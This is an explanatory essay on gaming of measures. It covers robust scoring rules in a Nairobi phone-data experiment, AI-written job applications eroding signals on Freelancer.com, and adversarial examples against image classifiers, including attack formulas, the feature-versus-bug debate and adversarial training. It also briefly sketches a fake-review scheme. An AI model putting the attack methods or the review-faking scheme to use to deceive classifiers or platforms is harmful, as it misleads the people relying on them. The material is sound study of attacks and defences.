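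High earners may make more calls because they can afford the airtime, in which case paying someone to make more calls wouldn't raise their earnings. But a trader who finds customers by phone might earn more by calling more. Either way, calls and income are correlated, and a rule fitted to that correlation rewards both kinds of caller. The Kenyan experiment wasn't designed to separate the two explanations. It used the income participants reported when they enrolled, so anyone whose earnings rose afterwards was still counted as having the old income.

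Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied a related problem in 2019, in which people choose how to divide their effort. Suppose an hour of study adds two points to a student's exam mark and one to the homework mark, while an hour of copying adds four points to the homework mark and none to the exam mark. If the exam and homework count equally, an hour of study is worth three points and an hour of copying is worth four, so the student copies. If the exam counts double, an hour of study is worth five points, so the student studies even though homework still counts.

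The researchers in Kenya instead gave a behaviour less weight if it was easy to fake, whether or not changing it would benefit the participant. A rule that encourages improvement might give a lot of weight to something easy to change, such as attending a free course, if it helps people repay. But using only features that cause the target means giving up others that merely predict it, and Björkegren and colleagues note that this can make predictions less accurate. A government trying to raise incomes might accept that, but a lender who only wants to know who will repay may not.

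Gaming can itself be informative when the people a sorter wants to reward find it easier than others do. In a simulation of this case in the 2026 appendix, the ordinary rule's squared error falls from 24.6 to 20.5 once people start gaming, and a robust rule's error is 10.4. When the people the sorter wants to reward find gaming harder, the ordinary rule's error rises to 80.1 and the robust rule's is 29.5. Economists' theory of signalling depends on such differences in difficulty. One of the Kenyan outcomes may be an example, because participants with advanced technical skills were slightly better at changing their habits, and some rules rewarded people for seeming to have those skills.

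### How far the results carry over

The stakes were small: a participant could earn at most about $10 a week, although that was more than the average Kenyan digital loan at the time, $4.80. A person might send 30 extra texts for a few dollars, but someone who wants $30,000 can spend months changing their phone use. The experiment did not measure how much harder or easier those changes would be for that person than for a typical participant.

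The phone data were also weak predictors of income and intelligence, explaining less than 3% of the variation in either during the control weeks. Even before anyone started gaming, a flat payment to everyone would have raised the error for these two outcomes by only about 1%. A lender with years of repayment records may have a much better rule, and so more to lose if customers learn to game it.

The estimated costs correctly predicted that disclosed robust rules would have lower error than disclosed ordinary ones, but overestimated the difference. The predicted pooled error was about $4.03 for robust rules, close to the actual $4.13, but $7.81 for ordinary rules, far above the actual $4.64. One possible reason is that participants responded less to losing money for a behaviour than to earning it, and the income rule relied partly on a penalty for texting. The researchers had little data on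 penalties and assumed that people would respond to them as strongly as to rewards.

Most lenders also see an applicant only once, whereas this experiment followed people for weeks. To imitate a lender's position, Björkegren and colleagues recalculated the costs using one randomly chosen reward week per person. The results, averaged over many draws, correlated almost perfectly with the originals. But a real lender would get only one draw, and the estimated effect of technical skill varied widely from draw to draw.

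The rules were simple, with at most three behaviours and a formula that participants could read. A commercial credit score may combine hundreds of features in ways that its designers find hard to explain. Such a rule would be harder to game, but it would also be harder to estimate how people would try.

The estimates of how hard each kind of phone use is to fake apply to people using their own phones in Nairobi in 2019 and early 2020. If phone companies cut the price of calls, or somebody sells an app that places calls automatically, the number of calls could become as easy to fake as the number of texts. The robust income rule, which relies mainly on calls, would then need new weights.

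## Job applications after language models made writing cheap

The Nairobi estimates would go out of date if calls became easier to fake, and something similar has already happened to job applications. A letter tailored to a particular job used to take some thought, but since late 2022, language models such as ChatGPT have been able to write one in seconds. Employers had treated such letters as a sign of a good worker, and an old economic theory explains both why that worked and how it could stop working.

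### Spence's model

The theory comes from the economist Michael Spence's 1973 paper on the job market, and *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) applies it to written applications. In Spence's model, a feature can carry information purely because some people can produce it more easily than others.

Suppose half the applicants for a job are able and worth $200 to an employer, and the other half are less able and worth $100. Employers compete for workers, so they offer what they expect a worker to be worth. If they can't tell the two kinds apart, they offer everyone $150.

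Suppose a well-tailored letter takes an able applicant $40 worth of effort and a less able one $120, and employers offer $200 to applicants who send one and $100 to the rest. Able applicants write letters because they come out with $160 instead of $100, while less able applicants don't because they would come out with only $80. Employers are then right to infer that letters come from able people, even though writing one doesn't make anyone better at the job.

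The signal works only if the reward for sending it, here $100, lies between the two costs. A lower cost for the able isn't enough. If a language model cuts both costs to a fortieth, the letter still costs the less able three times as much as the able, but everyone now sends one and employers go back to offering $150. The table shows what happens as the costs fall.

| Cost to the able | Cost to the less able | Less able applicants who write | Offer to letter writers |
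|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $120 | none | $200 |
| $30 | $90 | one in nine | $190 |
| $20 | $60 | two in three | $160 |
| $1 | $3 | all | $150 |

In the middle rows, less able applicants start writing letters until the offer has fallen so far that a letter is barely worth their effort. The letter therefore loses most of its value well before it becomes effortless to write. Once writing one takes almost no effort, everyone still has to send one, as long as employers treat a missing letter as a bad sign.

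An able applicant who used to net $160 now nets $149, while a less able one goes from $100 to $147. Employers pay the right amount on average, but an employer with a difficult job can no longer pick out an able person to do it. Able applicants don't always lose, though. If four in five applicants were able, employers who couldn't tell them apart would offer everyone $180, and even the able would do better than when they had to spend $40 on a letter.

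The strategic classification example assumed that all loan applicants found it equally hard to add a point to their score, whereas Spence's employer relies on some applicants finding the signal harder to acquire than others do.

An application written with AI can mislead an employer without containing anything false. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) reproduces an application that a worker wrote with an AI tool, for a job adding a scrolling section to a website. It describes the section the employer wants and claims more than seven years of experience. The employer could check the claimed experience against a work history, but checking the description wouldn't show whether the applicant had read the post, because the description is accurate whoever wrote it. Such a description used to suggest that the applicant had read the post and thought about the task, but it no longer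 does if a program did the reading.

### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

Freelancer.com is an online marketplace where employers post short jobs and workers reply with a price and a written proposal. Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. They divided the jobs into those posted before and after November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In April 2023 the site added its own tool, which writes a proposal when a worker clicks a button.

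To measure tailoring, the economists had a language model answer nine questions about each proposal, with 0, 1 or 2 points for each answer. Five questions were about the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood how complex the task was. The other four were about things a worker could reuse, such as relevant experience and clear English. The job-specific points count double, and the total is scaled to run from 0 to 18:

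score = 18/28 × (2 × job-specific points + general points).

A proposal got no job-specific points if it differed by less than 4% from another proposal by the same worker. On a small sample that people also graded, the program's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two readers' scores were to each other.

Galdin and Silbert could also estimate effort, because the site recorded when a worker first opened a job post and when they submitted the application. The gap averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT. The later figures in this table are from applications after March 26, 2024.

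| Measured on the site | Before ChatGPT | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| The same for one standard deviation more reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Change in score when the same worker spends twice as long | +0.43 | +0.35 without the site's tool, −0.24 with it |
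| Change in the chance of a five-star finish per extra point of score | +1.7 percentage points | none detectable |

Before ChatGPT, a worker with a more tailored proposal could charge about $26 more, when the average asking price was about $149, and have the same chance of getting the job. Employers paid for the job-specific part of the score, but the value they put on the general part was indistinguishable from zero.

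They seem to have had good reason. Workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Doubling the time spent was associated with a 3.5-point higher chance of a five-star finish before ChatGPT and a 3.2-point higher chance afterwards. So people who take trouble over an application still tend to do better work, but they can no longer be identified from their proposals.

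Proposals written with the site's tool averaged 11.88, a score few people had reached by hand. Workers who spent longer on these proposals scored slightly lower, perhaps because those who edited the draft cut some of its references to the job. Scores were more spread out than before, so employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they could learn less about the worker from the difference.

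These are comparisons over time, and other things also changed. The average job, for instance, drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and job posts grew longer. But the timing does point to language models. The same workers' average scores were steady until 2023 and jumped when the site introduced its tool. An extra three points had raised the chance of getting hired by 30–40%, but that advantage began to shrink after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10% after the tool arrived.

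The ratings are weaker evidence because only hired workers have them, and the later sample includes just 1,659 such workers. That sample is still large enough to make it very unlikely that the link is as strong as before.

### Simulating a market without letters

Nobody can directly observe the ability of each worker on the site, so Galdin and Silbert used a model to estimate how losing the signal affects who gets hired. They fitted it to data from before ChatGPT, inferring a worker's ability from how much effort they put into an application, given how much that effort improved their chances. They then simulated the same market without letters, so that employers could judge workers only by price, reputation, country and how soon they applied.

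In the simulation, employers hire workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers lose out partly because they tend to need more money to take a job. The estimated correlation between ability and the least a worker would accept is only 0.19, but when employers know little except price, they hire cheaper workers, who are slightly less able on average. Workers in the top fifth for both ability and cost lose the most, with their chance of getting hired falling by 24%.

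The combined loss to workers and employers is small, about 1%. Average wages fall by 5% and workers' overall gains from the market by 4%, but employers are very slightly better off, because lower wages more than make up for hiring weaker workers.

The 19% and 14% depend heavily on assumptions. The model assumes that effort is easier for abler workers, so it can't test whether Spence's condition holds. "Ability" here means whatever the letters signalled, and a worker might have other strengths that never showed in a letter. The simulation also treats letters as worthless, though employers in 2024 still put some value on them. Its results are probably best read as an estimate of where the market would end up if letters lost the rest of their value and nothing replaced them.

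### The launch of a writing tool

Cui and colleagues looked more closely at the months around April 2023, using 5.8 million applications on the same site for jobs in web programming and internet marketing. They measured tailoring by how much vocabulary a letter shared with the job post, giving more weight to unusual words. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use the new tool, so the economists could compare them with workers who couldn't. Using the tool raised a letter's tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations.

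Before the launch, letters that were one standard deviation more tailored were about 0.5 percentage points more likely to get a callback, which on this site means a private message from the employer. After the launch, this advantage fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

Tailoring also lost value in letters written without the tool. Its link with callbacks weakened by 36% for those letters, compared with 70% for letters written with the tool. Employers couldn't see who had used it, so an applicant who had spent an hour on a letter had no way to prove it. Some of the "unassisted" letters may have come from ChatGPT, though, which the site didn't record. Employers who had recently hired someone on the site discounted tailoring more than those who hadn't (51% against 29%), perhaps because they knew what applications used to look like.

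The 52% is a large fall from a small starting value. Even before the tool, tailoring accounted for less than 0.03% of the variation in who got a callback, after allowing for other features of the application. The two studies use the same website and overlapping months, so they don't count as evidence from two markets. Cui and colleagues add a sharper date and a different measure of tailoring, and their result agrees with Galdin and Silbert's.

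They found no change in how many jobs employers filled, how many of those jobs workers completed, or what workers charged. This fits the simulation's small overall losses, but it can't confirm that weaker workers were taking jobs from stronger ones, because the site has no separate measure of ability.

### Better letters and the same chance of an interview

Applicants for permanent jobs write longer letters, and recruiters look for different things in them. Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues ran two experiments with such letters for *Labor market signals* (2026), which the Journal of Labor Economics accepted in February.

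In the first study, 137 students at two Dutch universities had an hour to apply to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. Only half of them could use ChatGPT. Two recruiters from the company then graded each application without knowing about the experiment.

ChatGPT raised the letters' grades by 0.22 standard deviations, and weaker letters gained more than strong ones. The clearest gains were in the opening and closing paragraphs. But the recruiters' decisions depended mostly on the motivation section and the letter's clarity. Neither improved detectably, even though the students asked ChatGPT to write or rewrite the motivation section in about seven in ten conversations.

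Recruiters said they were about as likely to invite students from either group. But the experiment measured this with recruiters' ratings on a five-point scale rather than by counting interviews, and it included so few students that it could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

In the second experiment, 401 recruiters graded some of the same letters. They did no better than chance at identifying the ones written with ChatGPT's help. Disclosing that help made no difference on average, but recruiters rated the best letters more highly, and were more willing to invite the applicant, when they knew the student had written without help.

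### Help that removes noise

A writing tool can help less able applicants pass as able ones. It could also keep employers who judge applicants by their prose from underrating able people who write badly, especially in a second language.

In the example, 50 of the 100 applicants are able. If ten of those 50 have such poor English that a good letter would take them $150 worth of effort, they won't send one, and employers will think they are less able. A program that only corrects their English might reduce that to $40. They would then send good letters like the other 40 able applicants, and employers could identify all 50. A program that also tailors the letters lets all 100 applicants send a good one. The ten are no longer at a disadvantage, but employers can't tell from the letters who is able.

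There is good evidence for the first kind of help. In 2021, before ChatGPT, Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton gave some job seekers on an online marketplace a program that corrected the spelling and grammar of their résumés. Employers hired those job seekers 8% more often and seemed no less satisfied with their work. If poor English had been a reliable sign of a poor worker, we would expect the employers to have been less satisfied. The result is slightly at odds with Galdin and Silbert's finding that employers placed no detectable value on general writing quality, but the two studies looked at different websites and different texts.

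Language models don't always make a text clearer. The Dutch students' letters had 37% fewer errors with ChatGPT, but their words were longer and a standard formula rated the letters harder to read. These students had studied in English and made few mistakes to begin with, so there was less to fix than in the résumés.

After language models arrived, a tailored proposal on Freelancer.com became a worse guide to who would finish the job well, which suggests that the models did not mainly remove noise. Some able workers with weak prose probably benefited, and the site's tool increased tailoring most for workers whose letters had been generic. But neither study shows how many of those workers were good at the job.

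Galdin and Silbert suggest that the balance depends on why people are writing. On a crowded site, nearly every applicant wants to look like the best candidate for every job. Where work is easier to find, applicants have less reason to exaggerate and might use a language model to explain which jobs suit them. That would help employers too.

### Reviews and other replacements

Employers on Freelancer.com began to rely more on workers' records. The site calculates a reputation score, mostly from past jobs and reviews, and uses it to rank applications. Cui and colleagues found that the link between this score and callbacks became 22% stronger after the writing tool arrived, although the score's link with job offers hardly changed. Over a longer period, Galdin and Silbert found that the price cut equivalent to a one-standard-deviation increase in reputation rose by about two-thirds, as the table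 above shows.

Cui and colleagues describe work histories as harder to fake than letters, but they didn't test this. It is plausible because a worker normally has to do a paid job well to get a good review, and a language model can't replace the satisfied customer. An accomplice could, though. Suppose a site keeps a tenth of every payment. A friend could post ten $30 jobs, pay the worker for them and leave ten five-star reviews, and the worker could then return the $270 left after fees. The reviews would cost $30, though the site might notice the scheme. As employers come to rely more on reviews, faking them becomes more worthwhile.

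A worker can also build a reputation honestly by charging little at first. Galdin and Silbert use their model to estimate that over a quarter of workers would pay to get a job, and they think this is because a completed job brings later ones. These workers still have to do the work, so their reviews remain informative.

The shift is hard on newcomers, who can't get a review without a job. About 84% of the workers in Galdin and Silbert's later sample had never been hired on the site when they applied. School leavers and college applicants have no such record, so the people choosing among them have less to judge them by when written applications stop being informative.

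Employers could also try people out on short contracts, which Galdin and Silbert recommend. This comes closer to observing the target property but, like the factory's scanner, takes time and money.

Another possibility is to make applications cost something again. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes field experiments on large online job markets in which workers could signal their interest or availability at a small cost. In one, applicants could move an application to the top of the employer's list. The signals helped applicants and employers find each other, and the matches lasted.

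A fee that is the same for everyone can still separate well-suited applicants from badly suited ones, because well-suited applicants gain more by paying it. Suppose moving up the list costs $2, and getting the job is worth $50 to a worker. If moving up adds ten percentage points to a well-suited worker's chance of getting the job, it is worth $5 to that worker. If it adds only two points for someone badly suited, it is worth $1, and they won't pay. A language model can't lower the fee, although $2 is a bigger sacrifice for some applicants than for others, whatever their ability.

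## Images altered to fool a classifier

A modern image classifier relies on features that a training program found in labelled photographs. Nobody chose those features, whereas employers chose to read cover letters and most could say what they hoped to find in one. Some of the features are patterns that people can't see, so someone can alter a photograph of a cat too slightly for people to notice and still make the classifier label it a dog. The altered photograph is called an *adversarial example*.

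### How a classifier gets its features

Most image classifiers are neural networks, which use a large set of adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, to turn the numbers in a picture into a score for each class. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high consists of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a brightness for red, green and blue.

Training starts with random parameters and many images that people have labelled. For each image, the program computes a *loss*, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. It also computes the *gradient*, which is how much a slight change in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with more images until the average loss is small.

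This procedure does not favour the features that people use. If the cows in the training photographs usually stand on grass, a network can lower its loss by responding to green as well as to the shape of a cow. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, point out that ears and tails are no more useful to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. The target property is what people would say the picture shows, and the proxy features are whatever patterns the trained network responds to.

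### Finding the alteration

An attacker can run the same calculation on the picture instead of the parameters. Let *x* be the image, *y* its correct label, θ the parameters and *L* the loss. The attacker leaves θ alone and looks for the change δ that

maximizes *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every input *i*.

The attacker chooses a limit, ε, small enough that people won't notice the changes, and alters no pixel value by more than that.

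Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a quick approximate solution, the *fast gradient sign method*. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each number in the picture would increase the loss, so the attacker moves every number by exactly ε in the harmful direction:

δ = ε × sign(∇ₓ*L*).

A stronger method, *projected gradient descent*, takes many smaller steps. After each step, it recalculates the gradient and moves any number that has changed by more than ε back within that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The searches ended at many different altered images but at nearly the same loss, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

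An attacker who wants a particular wrong label, such as "dog", minimizes the loss for that label instead. Without knowing the network's parameters, an attacker can still train a similar network and fool that one, because an image altered to fool one network often fools others, even if they have a different design or were trained on different photographs.

### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and his co-authors explained the effect with a simple case. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, and a positive score means "cat". An attacker who moves every input by ε, down where its weight is positive and up where it is negative, lowers the score by

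ε(|*w*₁| + … + |*w*ₙ|).

With 150,528 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and an ε of 1/255, the score drops by about 5.9. A change of 1/255 is one step on the usual brightness scale for digital photographs. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, as in logistic regression, a drop of 5.9 lowers the classifier's estimated probability that the picture shows a cat from 95% to about 5%.

Random changes of the same size barely affect the score, because they mostly cancel out. If every weight were 0.01 in size and each input moved one step up or down at random, the score would typically move by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than if every change pushed it the same way. So a classifier can handle grainy photographs well and still fail on ones altered to fool it.

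Goodfellow and colleagues altered images to fool a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The changes, of up to a quarter of the brightness range, were visible, but people could still read the digits easily. The researchers argued that deep networks fail for the same reason as this linear model, since designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train.

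Later evidence counts against that last step. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested networks that divide the space of possible pictures into regions, with output that is exactly linear within each one. If the linear explanation were right, a picture and its altered version should lie in the same region. Instead, they lay in different regions, and the network was less linear along the path between them than along a path in a random direction. The arithmetic still holds for simple classifiers, but it doesn't explain why training would make even those classifiers give weight to patterns that people can't see.

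### Useful patterns that people can't see

Ilyas and his co-authors proposed that networks use these patterns because they help to classify ordinary pictures. In their definitions, a *feature* is any function *f* that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, let *y* be +1 for one and −1 for the other. A feature is *useful* if it goes along with the label on average:

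E[*y f*(*x*)] > 0.

It is a *robust feature* if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each picture:

E[min over δ of *y f*(*x* + δ)] > 0.

A *non-robust feature* is useful on ordinary pictures but fails the second condition.

Suppose that faint stripes are one brightness step lighter than average in every photograph of a cat and one step darker in every photograph of a dog, while a visible patch is 50 steps lighter in cats and 50 steps darker in dogs. Either feature predicts the label perfectly. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to two steps can turn a cat's stripes into a dog's, but can only reduce the patch from 50 steps lighter to 48. If each feature's usefulness is scaled to 1 before the attack, the attack lowers it to −1 for the stripes and 0.96 for the patch.

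To find out whether real photographs contain anything like the stripes, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that seemed to have the wrong labels. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original images.
2. They chose a wrong class for each training image and altered the image slightly until the network put it in that class. If the alteration were spread evenly, each number in the picture would change by a little over two brightness steps.
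3. They relabelled the image with the wrong class, so a picture that plainly showed a dog might now carry the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary images with correct labels.

In one version, the wrong class was random. In the other, it was always the next class on the list, so every dog, for example, got the same wrong label. Both versions were repeated with larger photographs from ImageNet, sorted into nine groups.

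| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original, correctly labelled | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random wrong label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, label of the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, so both new networks did far better than chance. The ImageNet figures are harder to judge because dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes in the nine groups, so a classifier that always answered "dog" might be right more than half the time.

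The 43.7% figure is the more informative CIFAR-10 result. That version paired what was visible in each picture with the wrong label, so a network that had learned only from visible shapes would have given an ordinary dog the next label on the list. To classify so many ordinary pictures correctly, the new network must have learned something from the alterations that also occurs in unaltered pictures.

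This would also explain why an altered image often fools several networks, since networks trained on similar photographs should learn similar non-robust features. The researchers trained five network designs on the altered images. The designs that learned most from them were also the ones that the first network's adversarial examples fooled most often.

### Objections to the experiment

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published several responses, with replies from the original team. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations had also added faint traces of robust features. Random labels initially have no link to a picture's visible features, so a network could learn from even a slight trace. Goh trained a very simple classifier using only ten features that he could prove were robust. It scored 23.5% after training on the random-label images, so robust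 features probably account for some of the 63.3%. After training on the next-class images it scored 6.8%, which is below chance and so does not undermine the 43.7% result.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without any altered images. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it was right about 63% of the time, and kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified, each with the network's wrong label. A new network trained on those images alone classified 49.7% of ordinary images correctly. Wallace argued that the wrong labels contained information about what the first network had learned. Ilyas and colleagues agreed in their reply, and gave the example of a network that links green backgrounds with frogs. It would label a horse in a field "frog", and a second network could learn from that mistake that green suggests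 frogs, which is often true.

Wallace's result makes the original result less surprising but doesn't refute it. Whatever passes from one network to another must still work on ordinary pictures. In the next-class version, it also had to come from the alterations, because relying on the visible features would have led to wrong answers.

Nakkiran (2019) posed a more serious challenge in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He altered each image to fool one network while ten others, trained on the same data, still classified it correctly. If the usual alterations work by adding patterns that many networks use, this procedure should leave those patterns out. He then repeated the next-class experiment with these images and with images altered in the usual way.

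| | Usual alteration | Nakkiran's alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network it was made for | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary images classified correctly after training on the altered ones | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Ordinary images given the next class's label instead | 27.3% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's images fooled their intended target just as reliably, but a new network trained on them learned almost nothing true about ordinary pictures. It learned from the visible shapes and gave most dogs the next label on the list. He concluded that some adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data, while others exploit "bugs", errors peculiar to one network.

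Bugs can appear even when the images contain no delicate patterns. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 images that were nearly all-black or all-white, a tenth of them with the wrong label. A simple rule based on overall brightness could withstand changes of up to 0.9 on a scale where white is 1 and black is −1. The network learned something like this rule early in training. As training continued, it also fitted the mislabelled images, and a change of 0.01 could then flip nearly every answer.

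The original team replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. Fixing the bugs would still leave the examples that do. This seems right, since in Nakkiran's table the usual method mostly found alterations that also fooled other networks.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features are useful when a network learns without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. Non-robust features did poorly there, while robust ones transferred well. Li and colleagues therefore describe non-robust features as shortcuts that suit a particular way of learning. These features still predict labels, but they may carry little other information about what is in the picture.

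### Too many features in too little space

Other explanations are geometric. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a forum essay, describes an experiment with two spheres, one inside the other, in a high-dimensional space. A network trained on a million points to tell which sphere a point was on made no errors on ten million new points. Yet the boundary it had learned was slightly wrong in most directions, so there were points it would misclassify. In a space with so many dimensions, random testing may never find such points.

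Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to the way networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has internal units by letting the features overlap slightly, provided that few of them appear in any one picture. This is called *superposition*. Suppose 50 other features each overlap with "dog" by 0.1. If an attacker activates each by 0.2, the "dog" signal rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, even though no dog has been added to the picture. Ordinary pictures rarely activate so many overlapping features at once.

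They tested this in very small networks that had to represent 100 features with only 20 units. Networks whose features overlapped more were easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced the overlap. In a larger image network, they found only that resistance to attack was correlated with signs of less overlap. They couldn't change the overlap directly there, so they couldn't test whether it made that network vulnerable. They believe no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted yet.

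The explanations may be compatible. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, built artificial data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. At all four settings, small networks trained to resist attacks discarded exactly the 70 weak features. Networks given ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those settings. On this account, a network that learns to resist attacks gives up non-robust features, and it needs less overlap because it has fewer features to store.

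The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, which makes the result less striking. With the published settings, an attack could change the input by several times the largest value of any weak feature, so keeping those features was bound to help little. Nobody decides in advance which features of a photograph are weak, and Elimadi says the next step is to test larger, real networks.

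### Training on altered images

The most widely used defence is *adversarial training*, which means training the network on altered images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a *minimax* problem, in which one side minimizes what the other maximizes:

minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ].

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem described earlier. In each round of training, the program finds a harmful change to each image, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. It must search again every round because the old alterations stop being the worst as the network changes. If each search takes seven steps, as it did for Ilyas and colleagues, training needs roughly eight times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training.

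Goodfellow and colleagues had trained a network on images altered by the fast, one-step attack. This cut its error rate on altered images of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the rate between 86% and 90%, as one might expect, since random changes have little effect on a score. Mądry and colleagues trained with the stronger search and found that a network needed far more capacity to withstand attacks than to classify ordinary images.

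Resistance usually costs some ordinary accuracy. These are results from Ilyas and colleagues for CIFAR-10, with the size of a change measured as the distance between the original and altered images:

| Training | Ordinary images | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on filtered images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |

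Adversarial training nearly doubled the error rate on ordinary images, from 4.7% to 9.2%. If all errors are equally bad, the training is worthwhile only when somebody has altered more than about 6% of the images by up to 0.5. A program that sorts holiday photographs may never encounter that many attacks, but a spam filter may encounter them constantly.

The last row points to a probable reason for the lost accuracy. The researchers made a filtered training set by adjusting other pictures until they matched the originals in the features that an adversarially trained network used. Other features no longer correlated with the labels. Ordinary training on this set, without any attacks, produced a fairly resistant network. Resistance therefore seems to come partly from leaving out non-robust features, which had helped the network classify ordinary images. But adversarial training doesn't always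 reduce accuracy. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that it slightly reduced ordinary errors, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

Tests can also overstate a defence's resistance, because they count only the attacks that the tester found. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, noted that three papers together had shown 18 proposed defences to be weaker than their inventors reported. One warning sign was a defence that seemed to do better against attackers who knew more about it. Such attackers can do anything that less informed ones can, so the test must have missed some attacks.

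Testers now mostly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of several attacks that needs no tuning. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it is the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark in the field. The best CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks, but that figure is now out of date. The current best score is the top one in RobustBench's ranking, and it applies only to the type and size of change that the ranking tests. Defenses still tend to lower accuracy on unaltered images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a modest loss for its own method and calls this a common trade-off.

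Even a high score applies only to the kind of change used in the test. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is almost unnoticeable to a person, but it can change many pixel values by far more than ε.

### Whether an altered image is a disguised item

Gilmer and colleagues call the problem an instance of Goodhart's law. That description fits well when the attacker exploits a non-robust feature. For example, a faint pattern predicts "dog" in ordinary photographs, and the attacker adds it to a picture of a cat, which still shows a cat. This is gaming because the pattern predicted dogs well until somebody had a reason to copy it. Faking the pattern is easy, since one gradient calculation can be enough and the picture looks no worse afterwards. Adversarial training also resembles the manipulation-robust rules from the Nairobi experiment.

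One difference is that nobody knowingly chose the pattern the network relies on. The factory worker knew that she was sorting by colour, shape and fur, so she could start squeezing the objects once painted rubes appeared. Engineers can't rule out a feature if they don't know the network is using it. They have to find pictures that the network gets wrong and retrain it, often without learning what it had relied on. This makes the failure harder to repair, but it is still a failure of a proxy. Barnyard grass would still have evolved to resemble rice if farmers had weeded by habit, without being able to say what they were checking.

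The altered picture of a cat also still looks like a cat to people, whereas a painted rube looks like a blegg to anyone who sorts by eye, and the factory needs a scanner to expose it. Engineers use a classifier because paying people to look at millions of pictures would be expensive. The difference between the two cases seems less important than it first appears, because an altered image has to resemble a dog only in the respects that the classifier responds to, just as melamine didn't have to look like protein to anybody as long as it added nitrogen.

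Nakkiran's images are harder to count as proxy failures. The patterns in them predict nothing in ordinary photographs, so the attacker hasn't broken a link between a proxy and a target. The attacker has only exploited an error the network makes on inputs its training images didn't cover. This is closer to extremal Goodhart, where a rule fails outside the range in which it was checked, although here an attacker looks for the failure. So whether an adversarial example is a proxy failure depends on how the attacker made it. Most images made by the usual methods do qualify, judging by how well they fool other networks.

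What people see partly overlaps with what networks respond to. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed what label a computer had given to adversarial images. They did much better than chance on most of the images.

Adversarial training seems to make networks' mistakes more like people's. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes experiments by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, who altered photographs to fool networks that had already been trained this way. The alterations were larger than usual, at 30 units, but two typical photographs differ by about 130. They changed what people reported seeing when a picture appeared for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect. The researchers had to make pictures that also fooled people in order to fool these networks, so the altered pictures were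 much more like ordinary disguises.

### What attackers do in practice

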